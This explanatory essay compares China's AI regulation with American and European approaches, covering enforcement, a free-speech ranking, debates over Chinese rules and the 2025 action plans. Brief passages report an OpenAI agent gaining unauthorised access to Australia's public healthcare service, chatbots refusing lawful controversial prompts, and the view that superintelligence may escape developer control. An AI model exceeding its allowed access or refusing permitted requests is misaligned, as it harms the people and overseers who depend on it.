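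China has said much more about frontier risk since the interview, but has added few binding duties. In September 2025, official bodies published a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, but companies don't have to follow it. In January 2026, Xi told party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to a New York Times article that The Star reprinted. Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" in September.

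The most important step was guidance that the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued on October 9, 2026. It called for a system to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, according to China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026). Such guidance sets tasks for officials. Developers would get detailed legal duties only from a later measure or statute, so Webster's description of the binding rules still largely holds.

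Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face "quite different" legal requirements for testing before release. California's law requires companies to plan for mass deaths or an AI beyond human control, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. China has the stronger tool because companies must pass a check before launch, but that check mainly covers content.

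### How strictly officials enforce the rules

Two of Webster's remarks in the same article help explain why rules that are strict on paper can be leniently enforced. He said that Chinese regulators expect AI to transform society and believe "the state should guide how it is transformative", but that they also have to weigh whether enforcing the rules would hurt "entrepreneurship and business vitality".

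Angela Zhang goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that the Interim Measures mainly target content and that officials will enforce the rest leniently, especially against large AI companies. In her view, the rules therefore offer "little protective value" to the Chinese public.

The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports Zhang's view that, outside speech and content, China is laxer than Europe and the United States. Much of the text of the Interim Measures supports her. They largely repeat duties from older laws. They also forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when they train models, for example, but don't explain what counts as infringement. The government has reasons to regulate the industry lightly, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data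 and buys their products. Zhang reads the softening of the 2023 draft as a signal to investors, regulators and courts that growth comes first.

Part of that comparison is out of date. On the American side, Zhang's paper relied on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which also covered discrimination and job losses, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Chinese regulators have also acted on more than political speech. They slowed approvals for self-driving systems after a March 2025 crash killed three students in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode, and their 2026 rules ban virtual partners for minors. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, says that enforcers have moved from writing rules to active supervision. Zhang's claim looks too strong for 2026, but she is probably right that companies worry most about content.

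Lenient enforcement can also end suddenly, so a company that has had little trouble with a vague rule for years can't be sure it is safe. In November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules on online lending, and the next day the authorities halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments and lending company. Zhang describes how other agencies then joined a two-year campaign that wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. She expects that a serious misuse of AI could cause a similar turn to strict enforcement.

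### A ranking of speech rules

If Zhang is right about content, a comparison of speech rules alone should put China far from the other two. The report led by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues finds exactly that. It scores six jurisdictions on how well their laws and policies protect free expression in generative AI, and a high score means more protection:

| Jurisdiction | Score |
|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% |
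| European Union | 91.3% |
| Brazil | 85.8% |
| South Korea | 70.0% |
| India | 58.5% |
| China | 12.0% |

Its contributors used international human rights law as their benchmark and examined general protections for speech, AI legislation, defamation, explicit content, hate speech, elections, copyright and measures that support expression. Turning legal judgements into percentages takes some discretion. The Future of Free Speech, the think tank behind the report, exists to promote free expression, and its own staff wrote the American and European chapters. The small gap between the United States and the EU therefore means little, but no reasonable change in method would close the 79-point gap between the EU and China.

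The ranking measures only one kind of strictness. A country could score well with no rules on personalised prices or biological weapons. South Korea's ban on deepfakes in election campaigns counts against it, even though many voters might want such a ban.

The researchers also tested eight chatbots with 512 lawful but controversial prompts, 64 for each, and combined the results with a review of company policies and transparency. The Future of Free Speech (2025) gave xAI's Grok 4 the highest score, 65.2%, and placed the two Chinese models last, with 31.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 21.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3. Although both Chinese companies work under the same national rules, only Alibaba's model was "uniquely restrictive" on sensitive subjects, so how much a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss depends partly on the company that built it.

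## The errors of dismissing Chinese rules and of idealizing them

Webster has never discussed these two errors together, but he has objected to parts of both. In the 2025 interview he told Hendrix that China's system was "robust" but that there was a lot in it to disagree with, especially the censorship. In his June 2026 essay for ChinaFile he wrote that the world can learn from China's efforts, since even governments with other goals may find out "which levers work and which don't". Other writers have made most of the arguments for and against each error.

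### "The Party is above its own rules"

Sheehan (2023) reports in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that foreign analysts and policymakers often treat China's AI rules as "meaningless pieces of paper," which he thinks is a mistake. They reason that Xi Jinping and the Communist Party leadership have unchecked power to disregard any rule, and that a rule its makers can disregard doesn't constrain anyone.

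China's AI rules are mostly addressed to companies, and the government can make companies follow them even though it is largely true that the leadership can disregard its own rules. To enter the algorithm registry, a developer must tell regulators how it trained and deployed an algorithm and which datasets it used, and must assess the algorithm's security. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a training data standard that requires a company to sample 4,000 items from a body of data and reject it as a source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information.

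Webster told Hendrix that AI companies in China are used to the rules and the campaigns to enforce them, both of which have existed for years. Companies also try to influence the wording of the rules, which they would hardly bother to do if the rules had no effect. Sheehan traces the term "deep synthesis" to Tencent, which promoted it as a more innocent-sounding name for deepfakes until regulators adopted it.

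The sceptics have a point about protection, because China's AI rules constrain companies much more reliably than they protect them. A Chinese company can follow every AI rule and still face orders that those rules don't cover. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, recalls that the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale on national security grounds.

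### "Regulating means losing to China"

Others dismiss Chinese rules as part of an argument about American policy. They assume that the United States and China are racing to build the best AI, that regulation slows companies down, and that China doesn't regulate its own companies. They conclude that the United States must not regulate either if it wants to win. Hendrix told Webster that the wish to win this race seemed to motivate supporters of the failed 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws.

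China does regulate its AI companies, but showing this doesn't settle the argument over American regulation, because people have also opposed American rules on the grounds that China has many. In May 2023, Axios reported that many people in the technology industry saw China's lead in regulation as an advantage for the United States, since they expected rules to slow AI development. If the United States should stay unregulated whether China has no rules or many, the content of Chinese rules is irrelevant to the argument.

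The premise that rules slow companies down is only partly right. Axios also reported that Beijing hoped clear rules would make people trust AI and so use it more. That is plausible for rules against fraud or unlabelled deepfakes, but much less so for the political content test, which costs companies money and does little for their customers. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum post on American AI policy, accepts that guardrails may stifle some innovation but argues that the American lead is large enough to allow for this. In the 2026 ChinaFile exchange, the editors called that lead narrow, while one contributor thought it was growing.

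Webster mainly objects to the idea of a single race. He wrote in ChinaFile that "artificial intelligence" covers facial recognition, drug discovery, chatbots and much else, and that each country is stronger in some areas than in others. A small lead on some test may make no practical difference, and a company's success may not serve its country. He found the most genuine national rivalry in military uses, most of which don't exist yet, and told Hendrix that it was "totally reasonable" for the Pentagon to worry about that rivalry. But it is hard to see how labelling AI-generated videos, or forbidding shops to overcharge loyal customers, could cause either country to lose a military lead.

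Sheehan's paper describes two traps in foreign commentary: dismissing the rules as irrelevant and using them as a political prop. His example of the second is Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who called China's efforts a "wake up call" in 2023 and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI. Schumer wanted more American regulation and believers in the race argument want less, but neither case requires reading the Chinese rules. Using the rules as a prop also differs from idealizing them, since Schumer presented them as a threat.

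### "China already has the rules we need"

People who idealize the Chinese system start from the fact that China has binding rules on subjects that lawmakers elsewhere, especially in Washington, are still debating. They add that these rules address harms that worry people everywhere, and conclude that other countries should copy China or follow its lead. Few writers make the whole argument, but parts of it are common. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) praised Chinese regulators for listening to industry and suggested that American regulators could learn from them. In August 2026, *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* described American policy as leaving a "void of conscience" that China was happy to fill.

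In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) criticizes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for independent evaluators inside AI companies, then regulation, then coordination among democracies and finally a global agreement that includes China. Carr objects that this treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that others must build first. China already has assessments, filings and government oversight, which in Carr's view "perform some of the same functions" as Amodei's evaluators. But Carr also says that nobody should transplant the Chinese rules, because China's institutions, legal traditions and priorities are different.

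Carr is right that China already has something to build on, but the comparison with Amodei's evaluators is weak. Those evaluators would be independent, while China's algorithm registry relies on developers to assess themselves and the pre-launch test mainly covers political and other banned content. Carr's best evidence on frontier risk is the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026. It has a dedicated mechanism for managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The earlier versions were not binding. Carr also quotes the Carnegie Endowment's description of the framework as a way to advance frontier safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions". That analysis dates from October 2025, before the third version, and describes a government trying to avoid binding rules.

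Other admirers point to China's political system. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* argues that the United States should compete with China at regulating AI well, and describes the Chinese government as "free from the burden of compromise". Yet Chinese regulators made concessions on training data in both the generative AI rules and the companion rules, and the AI Law has been stuck for years.

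Copying China's rules is also difficult because they censor as well as protect consumers. Sheehan thinks other countries can still borrow tools such as disclosure requirements and model audits for democratic oversight of automated decisions. They would have to adapt the registry, though, because it covers algorithms that could sway or mobilise the public, so the Chinese government's political worries determine what goes into it. A country more concerned about unfair hiring or lending could keep the filing and the self-assessment, but it would need a different test for who has to register.

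China's failures may be easier to learn from. In 2023, Sheehan called the draft requirement that training data and output be "true and accurate" a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. Regulators soon relaxed it. Any government considering a similar requirement can learn from that, whatever it thinks of censorship.

Some of the most interesting Chinese ideas are still proposals. A contributor to the ChinaFile exchange described a draft by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would fine companies at least twelve months' wages for retaliating against employees who report safety problems. It would also require providers of AI agents to let users withdraw an agent's authorisation and stop it. The contributor recommends such drafts as a source of ideas that other countries haven't tried, but it would be a mistake to cite them as existing Chinese rules.

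### The state's own AI, and who can object to it

Chinese AI rules constrain the state much less than they constrain companies. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to systems the police build for their own use. The Personal Information Protection Law covers government bodies but gives them broad freedom to use personal data to carry out their legal duties. Cronin (2023) noted in *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI* that China had robust rules for commercial AI and none for military AI, while the United States had the reverse. The EU's AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, but it restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places.

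Since July 2026, China's Ethnic Unity Law has required schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbidden parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law, and they expect the state to use its existing surveillance systems to help enforce it.

Chinese citizens can do little about this. Wang gives the example of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned against a national online identity system. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and state media attacked Lao. Wang adds that surveillance makes protest against it harder, because people have to find one another and communicate before they can organise.

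The calm in China isn't necessarily approval. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, against 35% of Americans. Wang argues that such figures "should not be taken at face value", since the state censors criticism of its AI policy and has crushed the independent groups that might organise opposition. That is good reason to distrust the 69%, but we can't tell from this what the figure would be in a freer country. Wang also says that many Chinese people may simply find AI useful.

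The public also has some power. One man's job was to check the quality of a language model's work. After an upgrade, his company said that AI could do much of the job, offered him a lower-paid one and dismissed him when he refused. According to a ChinaFile contributor, a court in Hangzhou found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. Sheehan also found that journalists and academics helped bring about the protections in the recommendation rules by documenting the dangerous conditions of food delivery workers. Both complaints were against companies, and Wang argues that nobody can press the same kind of complaint against the state.

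### The two action plans of July 2025

The United States published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later. Webster thought the American plan sounded roughly like a plan for domination and the Chinese plan like a generous offer to the world, but his view of the Chinese plan's substance was much less flattering.

Webster told Hendrix that the Chinese plan was a cooperative and open pitch. It made the United Nations and the needs of poorer countries central, and it proposed a global platform for sharing data. But he called the language "pretty fluffy". The plan committed China to nothing specific, and no other government had signed it. It promoted open-source AI but also said that AI must remain "controllable", and he couldn't see how the two fit together. He also pointed out that China has a practical reason to prefer the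 UN, where it holds a veto. That veto applies only in the Security Council, so it explains less about China's interest in other UN bodies.

The American plan had "Winning the race" on its cover and referred to global dominance, but Webster found similarities with the Chinese plan. Both encouraged open models and the use of AI to upgrade industry. Both governments also wanted other countries to join them, though the United States focused on like-minded allies and China on the developing world.

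His main worry was that he wasn't sure anything could regulate American companies if their own government left them unregulated. An international agreement might discipline Chinese companies, but other countries might only restrict what American companies did on their territory. The newer state laws have eased that worry, and by July 2026 the Trump administration had also started vetting the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks, according to the public radio station KEDM (2026). But the problem remains. Carr cites an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to Australia's public healthcare service as an example of America exporting the risks of its AI.

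China's plan has also become less vague. Brookings reports that Beijing wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, and China's legislature has now ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization. Webster was interested that the 2025 plan proposed a "multi-stakeholder" model, which would include people outside government, because China usually prefers to leave internet governance to governments alone. Wang later found, in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, that China's global framework still gives little attention to people outside government.

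Wong and Fedasiuk accept that the Chinese rules are real and coherent, and see them as a threat for that reason. They argue that China sells its standards together with cheap models and data centres. Countries that adopt those standards would suit Chinese companies, while American companies would have to censor their products, build a separate version or leave. They cite as evidence joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia. They don't name a country that has adopted China's political checks on training data, so the most worrying part of their argument is still a forecast.

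### "Democratic AI"

Some American companies idealize their own side. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* describes how OpenAI's chief executive presents a choice between AI built by the United States and its allies and AI that authoritarian governments use to increase their power. In May 2025, OpenAI offered to help other countries build AI infrastructure to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* quotes the company's view that working closely with the American government was the best way to spread it.

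Webster rejects the assumption that AI will be democratic because it is American. He was blunter with Hendrix than in his newsletter, calling the idea "completely nuts". He also thought it strange to assume that a superintelligent machine would stay under its developers' control, when many people who worry about AI safety expect the opposite.

A better argument for Altman's contrast is that, as Wang describes, American parents, unions, journalists and campaigners can publicly fight AI companies, sometimes in court, while their Chinese counterparts mostly can't. This difference is important, but it doesn't give the public any say in how OpenAI trains a model.

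Webster applied the same test to a question from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In April 2025, Schmidt told a congressional committee that every American would have an Einstein in their pocket within ten years, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" Webster agreed that Chinese censorship matters if people rely on a chatbot for information, and that military uses matter a great deal. But he didn't think a model's origin mattered for mathematics or programming. He wanted people who worry about Chinese AI to say exactly what worries them.

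### Words that change meaning in translation

Even careful readers can misjudge Chinese policy if they rely on familiar English terms. In English, "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, often means a machine that can do almost anything and whose arrival would transform the world, which Webster calls the "Everything Machine". The usual Chinese term translates back as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It distinguishes systems with many uses from specialised ones, and doesn't necessarily imply that they would transform the world.

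Some people in China do mean the Everything Machine, and Webster named the head of DeepSeek as one of them. Others mean a language model useful for many tasks. An American who always assumes the first meaning could mistake a plan to put chatbots in factories for a race to superintelligence, or a rule about chatbots for a plan to control superintelligence. Webster didn't think English speakers were much clearer, and joked that Mark Zuckerberg's version of "superintelligence" sounded like "Microsoft Word on steroids". He recommended asking people what they mean.

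The word "safety" causes similar trouble. Sheehan notes that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the Chinese government often uses it for the security of its own rule. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark with a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial claims and historical issues. Wang therefore warns American negotiators that Beijing counts ideological control as part of "AI safety". The two governments could agree that AI must be safe when the United States means preventing biological weapons and China also means controlling what AI says about Tiananmen.
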